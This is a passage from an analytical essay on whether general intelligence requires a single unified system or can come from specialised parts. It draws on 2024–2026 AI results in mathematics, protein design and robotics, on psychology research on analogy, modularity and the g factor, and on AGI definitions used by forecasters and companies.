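Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a researcher at Google, goes further in a book on the Antikythera website, arguing that a machine that learns to predict language well has to learn everything else that language depends on. He recalls that researchers used to call text prediction "AI complete", meaning that only a machine with general intelligence could do it properly, and concluded that next-word predictors would always be mediocre. In his view, they had found the route to general intelligence without noticing.

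One difficulty is the word "properly", since a model can predict most text very well and still fail where the most intelligence is needed. The loss for each token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. Suppose one token in 10,000 depends on a difficult proof. A model that can follow the proof gives the correct token a probability of 0.9, and one that can't gives it 0.01. The difference in loss is about 4.5 for that token but only 0.00045 when averaged over all 10,000. A low average loss is therefore weak evidence that a model can do the hardest things people write about. Perfect prediction is also the wrong standard, because intelligence alone can't predict some text, such as the next digit of a stranger's phone number.

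People also leave a great deal out of what they write, such as how hard to squeeze a wet glass. General-purpose models can now direct robot arms, which makes the roboticist Rodney Brooks's claim that language "is not related to the hard problems of robotics in any way", quoted in *Can bolting LLMs onto robots improve the robots' performance?*, look too strong. But the models are still worst at grasping, the kind of skill that text covers least.

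Finally, developers train current models on images and on problems whose answers a computer can check, as well as on text, so we can't attribute everything these models do to predicting words. Agüera y Arcas is right that language touches most subjects, but that doesn't show that predicting it requires or teaches every ability that general intelligence includes.

### Specialists and generalists at the Mathematical Olympiad

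The International Mathematical Olympiad gives contestants under 20 six problems worth seven points each. In 2024 Google DeepMind entered two specialised systems. AlphaProof searched for proofs in a formal language that a computer can check, and AlphaGeometry 2 solved geometry problems. According to Jurnalul's *Inteligența artificială a luat scor perfect la Olimpiada Internațională de Matematică* (2026), together they solved four problems, enough for a silver medal. People translated the problems into formal language for them, and the systems took up to three days.

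A year later, general language models did better. Chen (2026) reports in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* that models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 of the 42 points. They read the problems and wrote the proofs in ordinary language, within the contestants' time limit. Specialised systems built in 2025 might have improved just as much, so this isn't a direct comparison of the two approaches. But the general models no longer needed a separate system for geometry or a person to translate the problems.

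In July 2026 two Chinese systems, Huawei's Celia and Xiaohongshu's dots-note-3.0, scored full marks of 42 points on the maths Olympiad's problems. The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026) reports that only seven of the 666 human contestants matched that score. The companies received the problems after the human exam, had to meet a deadline and could not help their systems. The Olympiad's organisers graded the answers. An investor also gave the problems to four other models, including ones from OpenAI and Anthropic, and reported full marks for all of them, but AI agents graded those answers.

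One of the four came from Axiom Math, a company that specialises in mathematics. The Olympiad has therefore become too easy to show which approach is better, but it does show that a generalist can match specialists in a field where specialists led two years earlier.

### Proteins

Proteins are chains of smaller molecules called amino acids, and a chain's sequence largely determines the shape it folds into. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 models could design new proteins using only reasoning and ordinary code. Specialised biology models previously did this work.

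In the main laboratory test, GPT-6.2 had to design small proteins to attach to five targets, some of them involved in cancer or immune diseases. It received the shape of each target and the place to attach, and wrote code that generated suitable protein shapes. A specialised model, SolubleMPNN, then proposed sequences that might fold into those shapes, and other specialised models helped to choose which proteins to make. OpenAI's partner Onava tested 322 proteins, of which 35 (10.9 per cent) bound to their targets. More than half of those 35 bound to the same target, and only one bound to another.

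In other tests, GPT-6.2 also proposed sequences itself. It redesigned the parts of six small antibodies that bind their target, and 128 of the 182 designs still bound it. This is an easier problem because the starting antibodies already worked.

OpenAI also compared its models with specialists in computer tests, where OpenAI's models could not use specialised models or the internet. The first two results below come from Infobae's *OpenAI afirmó que GPT-6 diseñó proteínas que se unieron a cinco objetivos* (2026) and the others from IT之家's *OpenAI 称 GPT-6 无需“外援”即可设计蛋白质，实验室初步验证有效*. The internal model is a stronger model that OpenAI has not released.

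| Task | General-purpose model | Specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Build a protein around a given fragment | 43.7% (internal model) | 27.8% (RFdiffusion) |
| Design a protein with a given overall shape | 18.9% (internal model) | 17.1% (Proteina) |
| Predict how a small molecule attaches to a protein | about 93% (GPT-6.2) | 50% (DiffDock-L) |
| Predict a whole protein's shape from its sequence (maximum 1) | 0.38 (internal model) | 0.93 (ESMFold2) |

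The generalists were ahead or level on three tasks and far behind on the fourth, but they are improving at that one too. HeadTopics' *GPT-6シリーズが生物学に特化したAIなしでタンパク質を設計できることが判明、実験室での検証にも成功* (2026) gives average scores of 0.16 for GPT-5.6 and 0.26 for GPT-6.2. GPT-6.2 still scored slightly below RFdiffusion on computer measurements of proteins designed to attach to a target.

OpenAI has not disclosed what biological data its models learned from, so it is hard to tell how much of this is general ability. But simple recall can't explain everything, because in one experiment 38 of the 123 successful sequences matched the original protein at no more than half of their positions.

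The generalist's clearest advantage is that it can use information in almost any form. A specialised model accepts only certain kinds of input, and engineers have to change its software or retrain it to add another. In OpenAI's *GPT‑6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, researchers already knew which two atoms formed a bond, so they simply told the model and asked how the rest of the molecule would fit. *General-purpose language models are neurosymbolic reasoners able to annotate proteins from sequence* (2026) proposes using this flexibility to combine sequences with experimental results and published papers to work out what a protein does.

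Experts expect specialised systems to remain in use. Kasanmascheff's *OpenAI: GPT-6.2 AI Helped Design Proteins* reports that the structural biologist Martin Pačesa thinks they will keep an edge on most individual tasks. UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of its protein designs bound to targets* reports that OpenAI's own head of life sciences research, Joy Jiao, said key stages still need them.

### Robots

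On 25 November 2026, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis published a test of nine general-purpose models. Each model controlled a simulated humanoid robot by writing and running code. Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* describes two kinds of help the models had. A separate controller kept the robot balanced, and each model had five practice runs per task, after which it could save instructions for itself. The test then changed details such as the room's layout and lighting.

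OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 71 out of 100, including partial credit, and completed 61 of its 100 attempts. Claude Fable 5.2 came second with 57.5. All nine models got full marks for walking through a warehouse without moving any packages, but none of them put any laundry in a washing machine, and they placed a total of five dishes in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher. When a model moved a box onto a shelf, the robot squeezed the box between its palms instead of gripping it.

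This test had no specialists for comparison, but RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated tasks, did. After its release in September, GPT-6 Astra briefly led the ranking, ahead of models built for robots. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* explains that Astra excelled at tasks that needed some knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to make the largest possible number. It did badly at tasks that needed precise movements, such as putting tubes in a rack, and the best specialists did better on these. Astra might not have led if RoboDojo had included a few more of them.

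In tests that Anthropic reported in July, the best general-purpose model succeeded at 5.5 per cent of tasks with a robot arm, compared with 86 per cent for a specialist. But generalists have improved quickly. On one task in a different test, placing a block in a bowl, the success rate rose from 5 per cent for Claude Fable 5 to 95 per cent for GPT-6 Astra.

Whole jobs remain much harder than single movements. *AI vẫn bất lực khi điều khiển robot* (2026) describes Robots' Last Exam, a simulated test of 16 complete jobs, such as preparing a drink in a café. Fable 5.2 finished five jobs and GPT-6.2 Astra finished one when the models controlled free-floating grippers, but none of the nine models finished any when controlling a two-armed robot with a realistic body. Fable did complete 46 of 80 short tasks that started from a prepared scene, so part of the difficulty is connecting one step to the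 next.

### Where a dedicated system still makes sense

Speed is the specialists' main advantage in robotics. A robot that pauses for several seconds before each movement can't catch a falling cup. Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* compares two models on putting a block into a bowl covered with paper. The general-purpose Claude Opus 5 took seven minutes, while the specialist took seven seconds.

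Size is part of the reason. The robot model π0 has 3.3 billion weights and plans a second of movement in 73 milliseconds. GPT-6 Astra is thought to have trillions of weights, far too many to run on a robot, so a robot would have to reach it over the internet and would stop working if the connection failed. *Robot-Use Agents*, an essay from MIT, adds that established systems may be more reliable where safety is critical.

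Running a large model is also expensive. In an experiment by the robot-testing group Robocurve, GPT-6.2 Astra used robot arms to stand three bottles upright. Each attempt cost an average of $164 in computing, and half of the attempts failed. Better control software let the same network send several commands at once, which helped it succeed in all ten attempts and cut the cost to about $13 per attempt, still a high price for such a simple task.

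Go and chess programs keep their lead for a different reason. They can practise millions of games with perfect feedback, and they can search thousands of positions with the computation a language model uses to write a few sentences. In general, a specialist is still worth building when a task is common, stable and easy to score, or when it needs a fast response. A generalist is better when the tasks vary, when there are too few examples to train on, or when the job depends on information that nobody designed an input for.

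### What transfer adds, and who gets the credit

Transfer lets a network learn a new task from fewer examples and use what it knows about one subject while working on another. Specialists that start from random weights and learn separately can't benefit from transfer.

But specialists don't have to start from random weights. In 2023 Google took a language model that could interpret images and trained it on 130,000 robot demonstrations to make RT-2, which controls a robot arm. Many robot specialists now start this way. Specialists built from the same network all benefit from what it learned, but once they are trained separately, they no longer share what they learn. If one robot then learns to open a new kind of jar, the others don't, unless somebody trains them on its recordings.

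A generalist that uses specialists as tools has both kinds of advantage. The combination is one product made of several networks, so it can be counted as one system or many. A more useful test is to remove a part and see what the rest can still do. If SolubleMPNN is removed, GPT-6.2 can still propose protein sequences, translate letters and play chess, though badly. SolubleMPNN on its own can only propose sequences, and it can't understand a request in words. Most of the breadth therefore comes from the generalist, even when a specialist does part of the work better.

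Connecting a language model more closely to a specialised network doesn't necessarily improve the result. In Calpha, the language model produces a special token to trigger a prediction of a protein's shape, and a specialised network then makes the prediction from the language model's internal numbers. On one standard set of proteins, Calpha scored 0.635, while a similar specialised network without the language model scored 0.682. The two were trained differently, so the language model may not be the cause of the lower score. Liu and colleagues hope that reasoning in words will eventually improve the predictions, but they haven't tested this.

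The removal test has a different result for humanoid robots. In July 2026 Anthropic found that general-purpose models mostly failed when they had to move a robot's joints directly, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a controller that had already learned to move. The models in Artificial Analysis's test also relied on a separate controller for balance. The system that can walk a robot through a warehouse therefore includes the controller as well as the model.

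## Whether human intelligence is one ability or many

People are the standard example of general intelligence, so how human minds work affects what we should expect a machine to need. If people can do many kinds of task because their minds have many specialised parts, we can't rule out a collection of specialised systems just because it has parts. If people rely on one ability for all these tasks, that is a reason to look for a similar ability in machines, although a machine might become general in some other way.

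### More with less

Krakauer and colleagues describe intelligence as doing "more with less". A calculator contains many efficient methods, but it can't detect that two of them are alike or adapt one to a new purpose, whereas people can reuse one idea in many places. Their main example is the inverse square law. When you double your distance from a small lamp, the light reaching you falls to a quarter. Gravity, electric force and the intensity of sound follow the same rule, so someone who understands one case already understands much of the others.

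They also point to how quickly people learn from an explanation. In one experiment, monkeys and people learned two sets of pairings between arbitrary symbols. By trial and error, both could develop a pattern of brain activity that let them work out which set applied. People could also develop this pattern within minutes if someone explained the task in words.

Kilov replies that people mostly do "more with more", adding specialised knowledge until few situations are new to them. Kilov's case for calling a collection of narrow experts intelligent therefore depends on evidence about how well people transfer what they know to new situations.

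### Analogies that people miss

The best-known evidence comes from Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*. They asked students how a doctor could destroy a stomach tumour with rays. Strong rays would also destroy the healthy tissue they passed through, and weak rays would leave the tumour unharmed. The solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour.

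Some students first read a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Mines under the roads will explode if a large force passes over them, so he sends small groups along different roads to arrive together. In one experiment, students memorised this story and two irrelevant ones for what they thought was a memory test. Some then received a hint that one of the stories might help with the medical problem.

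| What the students received | Students | Full or partial solution |
|---|---|---|
| No story | 50 | 8% |
| The story to consult, with a hint | 47 | 76% |
| Three memorised stories, with a hint | 12 | 92% |
| Three memorised stories, no hint | 15 | 20% |
| One memorised story, no hint | 17 | 41% |
| The story after a first attempt, no hint | 20 | 35% |

The 20 per cent figure represents three students. Two of them gave only partial solutions and had not thought of using the stories. Students who were given no hint remembered the general's story as well as those who were given one.

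Some of these groups were very small, but other research supports the pattern. Pedone et al. (2001) summarise the whole series of experiments, in which about 10 per cent of people solved the problem without a story, about 30 per cent solved it unprompted after reading one, and roughly another 50 per cent solved it after a hint. Bauernschmidt, in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory*, repeated the original experiment and found that people without a hint did no better than people who had read no story. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) note that beginners often use a worked example to solve another problem in the same field, but seldom do so unprompted when the two problems come from different fields and look different.

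Even with a hint, people sometimes fail to apply a method they have learned to a similar problem. In a study by Novick and Holyoak (1991), students learned to solve a problem about planting a garden, then tried similar problems about arranging a marching band and packing biscuits. A problem of this kind might ask for a number of plants that always leaves two over, whether the rows hold four, five or six. The smallest useful answer is 62, which is two more than 60, the lowest number divisible by all three. According to Kilov, only 50 to 68 per cent of students solved the new problems even when the researchers told them exactly which numbers corresponded.

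Kilov concludes that analogy is too rare and difficult to be the basis of ordinary intelligence. But the results with a hint are as important as those without one. Students who missed the connection resembled a collection of specialised systems with a poor selector, because they had stored the right idea but failed to retrieve it. Given a hint, most of them could use a story about soldiers to work out a treatment for cancer. AlphaZero's chess network could not use a hint about shogi in this way. So the experiments show that people are bad at noticing distant analogies, but also that their knowledge is less isolated than it seems.

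### Narrow experts

Kilov also cites many studies in which expert skill did not carry over to other tasks. Neurologists did badly at diagnosing heart cases. Radiologists, who search images for a living, were no better than other people at finding the hidden figure in a *Where's Waldo?* picture. Surgeons' earlier practice on a virtual-reality simulator predicted their performance on it, but their years in surgery and number of keyhole operations did not. This last result may be due to the simulators rather than to limits on surgeons' skill, since another study Kilov cites found that simulator scores were a poor guide to performance in real operations.

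Experts can also struggle within their own field when something changes. Chess masters remember positions from real games far better than beginners do, but most of this advantage disappears when the pieces are placed at random. When researchers changed the rules of bridge, the best players had the most trouble adapting. Experienced accountants had more trouble than novices applying a tax law that replaced an old one. In another study, chess players solved four puzzles with the same trick, then used it on a fifth and missed a better solution that less experienced players found. Kilov had already collected such cases in *The brittleness of expertise and why it matters* (2021).

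Kilov's explanation is that harder tasks leave less room for error. Magnus Carlsen, the former world chess champion, could beat an amateur after almost any opening, but against an equal he needs precise knowledge of particular positions. A pocketknife can open a bottle of wine, but a corkscrew does it better, although it has few other uses.

Scientific discovery looks like a better case for Krakauer and colleagues, since some scientists seem to have one unifying idea after another. Kilov attributes much of this to luck. On one theory of creativity, people produce many ideas without knowing which are good and keep the few that work, so those who produce the most have the most successes. If 10,000 people each toss a coin 20 times, about 200 of them will get at least 15 heads by chance. (Kilov's figure of about ten understates the point.) Luck may explain why one scientist has three great ideas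 and another has none, but not why an idea like the inverse square law works in so many fields once somebody has found it. Kilov accepts that this is a genuine case of general thinking.

### Narrow skills and the ability to learn them

The evidence supports Kilov's claim that expert skills are often narrow, but that doesn't mean the ability to acquire them is narrow too. AlphaZero's networks, for example, are narrow, but the method that trained them is much less so. Similarly, a neurologist who misdiagnoses a heart patient could have trained as a cardiologist, and still could. Chollet's definition of intelligence relies on this difference between having a skill and acquiring one.

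We would need other evidence to show that the ability to learn is specialised, such as people who learn one kind of thing easily and can't learn another at all. A child with dyslexia, for example, may have great difficulty learning to read and none with arithmetic. But most people can learn the basics of a very wide range of occupations.

Experts of every kind, like the specialists in a firm, share everyday abilities outside their specialities. Kilov's picture of isolated islands omits these shared abilities, which make it possible to learn new skills from other people.

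Part of Kilov's case survives these objections. If a chess master's knowledge is largely a vast store of familiar patterns and we still call it intelligent, we can't deny that a machine is intelligent merely because its skill at chess, or at any other task, has the same basis. But this only defends individual skills, because a machine with a million fixed skills would still lack the human ability to add another.

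### Modules in the mind

Jerry Fodor's *The Modularity of Mind* (1983) gives a more precise version of the idea that minds have specialised parts. It divides the mind into modules and central systems. A module handles one kind of input, works quickly and automatically, and can't use most of what the person knows. Vision is an example. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because one has arrowheads pointing outwards and the other inwards. They still look unequal to someone who has just measured them, because the part of the mind that judges length can't use that knowledge.

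Fodor thought that central systems, which decide what to believe and do, could not be modular. Suppose you are wondering whether the milk in the fridge is safe to drink. A flashing kitchen clock may matter, because it suggests that the power went off during the night. A module with access only to information about milk would miss this. Almost any fact can be relevant to any belief, so the system that forms beliefs needs access to everything the person knows. On Fodor's view, the human mind is a set of specialised modules connected to a general system.

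The psychologist Leda Cosmides and the anthropologist John Tooby extended the idea of modules to central thought, a position known as massive modularity. They argue that evolution favoured success at particular problems, such as choosing food, avoiding predators and finding a mate. In their view, these problems need different solutions, and a mind with no built-in guidance would have too many possibilities to consider.

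Cosmides and Tooby's main evidence comes from a logic puzzle. Four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People are asked which cards they must turn over to check the rule "if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other". The answer is A and 7, but fewer than a quarter of people typically get it right. In another version, the rule is that only adults may drink beer, and each card has a customer's drink on one side and their age on the other. The cards show beer, cola, 25 and 16. Most people correctly choose beer and 16, although the logic is the same. Cosmides and Tooby concluded that people have a specialised ability to detect cheats.

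The results show that reasoning depends on its subject matter, but not necessarily that people have a separate module for detecting cheats. People also do well with safety rules, such as "if you handle this chemical, you must wear gloves", even though breaking them cheats nobody. Cosmides and Tooby attribute this to a second module, for detecting dangers. Some critics instead propose a single, broader understanding of what people must and mustn't do. Others point out that the everyday versions of the task make it clearer which cases matter.

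Fodor rejected massive modularity partly because of a problem that also affects artificial selectors. Before a module for detecting cheats can work, something has to recognise that the situation involves an exchange. That part of the mind has to deal with every kind of situation, so it seems less specialised than the module it serves. Defenders reply that no central selector is necessary, because each module can check all inputs and process only the suitable ones. This resembles the global workspace, where modules compete to contribute.

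Another objection is that modern chemistry, which is only a few centuries old, is far too recent for humans to have evolved a module for it. The same is true of computer programming, driving and tax law. This rules out an innate module for each subject, but supporters of massive modularity don't claim that such modules exist. They think chemists combine older abilities, such as picturing objects in space, estimating quantities and understanding causes, each of which is also useful elsewhere. This is the toolbox idea again, so it raises the same question of what combines the tools.

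The philosopher Peter Carruthers proposes that language does much of the combining of information from the mind's separate modules. He draws on experiments in which people or animals search for a hidden object after losing their sense of direction in a rectangular room with one coloured wall. Rats and young children often searched as if they had noticed the room's shape but not the wall's colour. Adults used both, but many searched like the children when they had to repeat someone's speech at the same time. Carruthers suggests that a sentence such as "it's to the left of the blue wall" joins information from two modules. But later experiments found that fish could combine shape and colour, and that young children did so in larger rooms, so language can't be the only way to combine them.

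Learning can also produce specialised parts that the mind didn't start with. Writing is only about 5,000 years old, yet people who learn to read develop a region of the brain that responds strongly to written words. Evolution can't have produced a region for reading, so a more flexible process must have adapted existing brain tissue to it.

Although these theories disagree about how specialised the mind is, all of them connect its specialised parts in some way. Fodor connects them through a general central system, Carruthers through language, and others through competition between modules. The human mind is therefore good evidence that a general system can have specialised parts, but not that such parts are enough by themselves.

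### Whether people are general at all

A more radical view is that human intelligence isn't general. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, argue that evolution made people good at what they needed to survive, and that we overlook our limitations elsewhere because we rarely encounter them. They argue that Magnus Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards, since an ordinary computer can play far better. They also note that people are very poor at echolocation, which bats use to find their way in the dark.

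Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They argued that a brain is general because it could learn anything a computer can calculate, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real people have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

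The reply is correct, but the fraction is a poor measure of generality. Suppose a rule takes 20 yes-or-no answers and returns yes or no. There are about a million combinations of answers, and a rule can assign yes or no to each one independently. Nearly all such rules have no pattern, so nobody could learn one except by memorising about a million entries. No person or machine of practical size could master more than a tiny fraction of these rules, and there would be little point in trying. General intelligence should be judged by the range of tasks a person or machine can do, counting only tasks that have some structure and that somebody might want done.

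Carlsen's weakness against computers shows a limit to human skill. Generality concerns how many different things people can do, so his weakness doesn't show that people are narrow either. Someone who plays chess, cooks, drives and speaks three languages, all moderately well, has more breadth than a program that plays only chess perfectly.

Goldfeder and colleagues want Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI) to replace AGI as a goal. An SAI could learn to outperform people at any task they can do, and could learn useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure it by how fast it learns new skills. They expect the best systems to specialise, and argue that a system that folds proteins shouldn't be the one that folds laundry, because learning an unrelated job would waste limited resources.

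They support this with the "no free lunch" theorem, which proves that no learning method is better than any other when averaged over all possible problems. But that average includes the patternless problems described above, and many of the problems people actually have share some structure, so the theorem doesn't show that a generalist must be worse at those. The recent protein results are also mixed evidence, since a general-purpose model beat specialised programs at some design tasks but was far behind a specialised program at predicting shapes.

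SAI is also closer to general intelligence than its name suggests. A system that can learn almost any useful task is general in Chollet's sense, even if it produces a separate specialist for each one. Goldfeder and colleagues expect SAI to contain several kinds of model, and compare it to the brain, which they call "a system of systems". They are therefore arguing for a collection that can extend itself, which raises the same question as Drexler's services about what judges the results.

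### The general factor in people

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well at one mental test tend to do well at others, even when the tests seem unrelated. For example, someone with a large vocabulary is more likely than average to be good at arithmetic and at rotating shapes in the mind. Spearman proposed that one underlying ability, which he called g, contributes to performance on all the tests.

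A general factor is a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the correlation among scores on different tests. One common way to find it is to calculate the weighted total of the scores that captures as much of the variation between people as possible, which statisticians call the first principal component. If k tests all correlate with each other at r, its share of the variance is

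(1 + (k − 1) × r) / k

With ten tests and a correlation of 0.5, the share is 5.5 / 10, or 55 per cent. If the tests were unrelated, it would be 10 per cent. David Krakauer, one of the three researchers who argued for "more with less", reports in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) that the share is typically 40 to 60 per cent in human data.

The general factor, g, is one of the most reliable findings in psychology. General factors from different sets of tests correlate at above 0.95, and they help predict people's education, health and performance at work. Psychologists usually place g at the top of a hierarchy, with broad abilities such as reasoning with new material and using acquired knowledge below it, and many narrower abilities below those. So the same data support both a general dimension and specialised abilities.

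However, a general factor describes differences between people, not how many things each person can do. If everyone in a town had the same high score on every test, no general factor could appear, even though they would all be generally intelligent. Krakauer also distinguishes the statistical pattern from the claim that a single property of the brain, such as processing speed, causes it. Similarly, a price index summarises price changes across thousands of shops but doesn't cause them.

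### How many separate elements can produce one factor

In 1916 Godfrey Thomson showed that a general factor can appear without a general ability. In his sampling model, the mind has many small, independent elements, and each test draws on a random selection of them. Scores on two tests correlate because some elements contribute to both.

Suppose that there are 1,000 elements and that their strengths vary between people independently and by the same amount. A score is the sum of the elements the test uses. If each test uses half of them, a random pair of tests will share about 250 of their 500 elements. The correlation is the number of shared elements divided by the number in each test:

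250 / 500 = 0.5

If one test uses a share p of the elements and another uses a share q, the expected correlation between them is about √(p × q). Tests that use more elements correlate more strongly with other tests, so they look like better measures of general intelligence.

With ten such tests, the first component would account for about 55 per cent of the variance, which is within the human range. Yet the model contains no general ability. Each element has a 1 in 1,024 chance of taking part in all ten tests, so on average only about one of the 1,000 does.

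In Thomson's model, the mind has many elements, each useful for about half of all tests. If Thomson was right, people constantly reuse the same elements for different tasks. The model is therefore different from a collection of separate programs for chess and translation, although it is sometimes taken to support specialised minds. Under this model, programs that shared no elements would have uncorrelated scores.

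Mutualism, a model that Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed in 2006, gives another explanation. In this model, abilities start out independent and help each other grow. For example, a larger vocabulary makes reading easier, and reading teaches new words. In a simplified version with two abilities, each ends up at

x₁ = K₁ + m × x₂  
x₂ = K₂ + m × x₁

K₁ and K₂ are the levels the two abilities would reach alone, and m is how much each benefits from the other. If K₁ and K₂ are unrelated and vary equally, the final abilities correlate at 2m / (1 + m²), which is about 0.47 when m is 0.25. The general factor then results from development, and a child's abilities would become connected without any one of them controlling the others.

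These models can produce the same correlations as Spearman's single ability, so the correlations can't show which explanation is right. But the explanations imply different effects of training. If one ability were responsible for everything, improving it would improve performance on every test. If Thomson was right, practice would help only on tests that shared the elements it strengthened. Under mutualism, the benefit would spread gradually from one ability to others. The poor transfer that Kilov describes counts against the idea that practising one skill raises general ability, but it doesn't refute g, because practice might leave the underlying ability unchanged.

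### The general factor in AI models

Researchers have applied the same statistics to AI, treating each model as a person and each benchmark as a test. In *From Benchmarks to Skills*, Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) call the analogy mathematical, not cognitive. The calculation needs only a table of scores, whatever produced them.

The research group Epoch AI publishes a Capabilities Index that combines 41 benchmarks into one score. The index estimates how hard the benchmarks are by comparing models that took several of them, and gives a higher score to models that do well on harder ones. This allows comparisons between old and new models that never took the same test. In its analysis of benchmark correlations, Epoch found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean that two benchmarks put the models in exactly the same order. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks of the same type,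 such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks of different types. Epoch's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found that the first principal component accounted for about half of the variance in the data behind the index.

Other studies have found an even larger general factor. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, describes Ilić and Gignac's analysis of 591 models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) covers 156 models. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many*, used 96 configurations, each a model at a particular reasoning setting.

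| Study | Models | Benchmarks | Variance the general factor accounts for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 65.6% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79.4% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

These percentages aren't strictly comparable, because the studies used different tests, models and methods. The number of factors also varies. Burnell and colleagues found three (comprehension, language modelling and reasoning) in 29 language models, while Maimon and colleagues found eight in a sample of 60. *ADELE technical blog* cites such conflicts as a sign that studies haven't met the conditions for this kind of analysis, such as using tests broad enough to cover the relevant abilities.

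One number summarises an AI model's scores well, but some differences between models remain after accounting for the general factor. Epoch's second component, named "Claudiness", was only borderline significant, but it separated Anthropic's Claude models from OpenAI's. Models that scored high on it were relatively good at working as agents and relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. In Zhu's study, a simple average of a model's other scores predicted 77 per cent of the variance in its results on economically useful tasks, while three factors predicted 81 per cent.

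Krakauer thinks the general factor is declining as models specialise. On five benchmarks, it accounted for 92 per cent of the variance among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 77 per cent among those released in the following six months. Each group contained only seven models, so the fall could easily be due to chance in which models were included.

Krakauer also removed the general factor and found that most of the remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. He interprets this as a trade-off, in which improving one ability weakens another. But the calculation would produce negative correlations even without a trade-off. When five tests contribute almost equally to the general factor, removing it leaves scores that add up to nearly zero for every model, so a model above zero on some tests must be below zero on others. The average correlation then has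 to be about −1/4, almost exactly what Krakauer found. Which tests go together may still be informative. For example, competition mathematics and doctoral-level science remained positively correlated, as did school arithmetic and writing code.

### What correlation across models can't reveal

A general factor across AI models doesn't show that one mechanism inside each model produces all its abilities. Models differ in many ways that affect every score at once. For example, newer models are usually trained with more computing power, better data and better methods. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of about 0.6 between their general factor and the number of weights in a model. In Zhu's data, release date alone accounted for about half of the variation in the main factor.

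Researchers can try to remove these influences. When Krakauer subtracted the average improvement over time from each benchmark, the first component's share fell from 90 to 77 per cent. A similar adjustment by Zhu lowered the main factor's share of the benchmarks' common variance from 74.5 to 59.6 per cent, but given the uncertainty, the true change could have been zero. A large general factor seems to remain among models of similar age. But these models can still differ in size, budget and data quality, so the adjustment doesn't isolate what causes the factor.

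Separate specialised systems could produce the same statistics. For example, 100 companies might each sell a collection of ten unconnected programs. A company with more money makes all ten of its programs better, and luck affects each program independently. If money and luck affect scores equally, any two programs' scores will correlate at 0.5 across the companies, and a general factor will account for 55 per cent of the variance. These figures match those in Thomson's model, but here the programs have no elements in common, and the general factor comes from differences in the companies' budgets.

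Something similar may be happening with real models. In *Claudiness*, Epoch AI contrasts a "deep" explanation, in which one underlying ability improves everything, with a "contingent" one, in which developers work on each ability separately because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same either way. The Claude models' relative weakness in mathematics is slight evidence for the contingent explanation, since Anthropic's work on coding agents didn't make them equally good at everything else. Developers' heavy spending on industry-specific training data also supports it.

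The general factor among models may not be the dimension on which they differ from people. Most people find simple visual puzzles easy but do little better than guessing on doctoral-level science questions, while many language models have shown the opposite. A single scale of ability cannot explain both results, because it would rank either people or the models higher on both tests.

To find out whether abilities share a mechanism, researchers have to change one ability and measure the others, as Liu and colleagues did when they trained language models on protein structures. One of those models also improved at other tasks, which suggests that at least some of what it learned about proteins was useful elsewhere. Researchers could not have learned this from a table of scores from different models.

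## How tests, AGI claims and laws count several systems

Forecasters, companies and lawmakers already need rules for what counts as generally capable, though researchers don't yet know whether a model's abilities share a mechanism. Their rules differ on whether a collection of specialised systems can qualify.

### Would a collection pass?

A collection would probably fail the definition used by the forecasting website Metaculus. In Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, people predict when "a single unified software system" will be able to do all of the following:

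- pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, a chatbot award
- score at least 90 per cent on Winograd schemas, sentences in which a reader needs common sense to tell what a pronoun refers to
- match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US university entrance exam, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT papers in its training data
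- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms, with less than 100 hours of play

Metaculus explains that "unified" rules out a system "cobbled together as a set of sub-systems specialized to tasks like the above". As a check, the system must be able, for example, to explain its reasoning on an exam question, or to report its progress and name objects while playing a game.

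The best-known surveys of AI researchers use a definition that doesn't specify whether one system must do every task. According to AI Impacts (2014, since updated), the 2016 and 2022 surveys asked about "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents were told to ignore jobs in which being human is an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to consider whether machines could do the work, not whether anyone had adopted them.

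The word "machines" allows for a collection, but "every task" is a very demanding condition because it includes assigning work, coordinating projects and writing new software, which employers pay people to do. A collection that met the definition would need parts that choose between specialists, coordinate them and build new ones. Metaculus has such a short list of tasks that a company could build four programs to do them, so it needs a separate rule requiring a single system. Such a rule adds less when the list of tasks is longer.

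OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition also allows several systems, and it requires them to outperform humans at only most of this work. Machines might do much more than half of the work by value while people still coordinated it and learned the new jobs. It is debatable whether those machines would be "highly autonomous".

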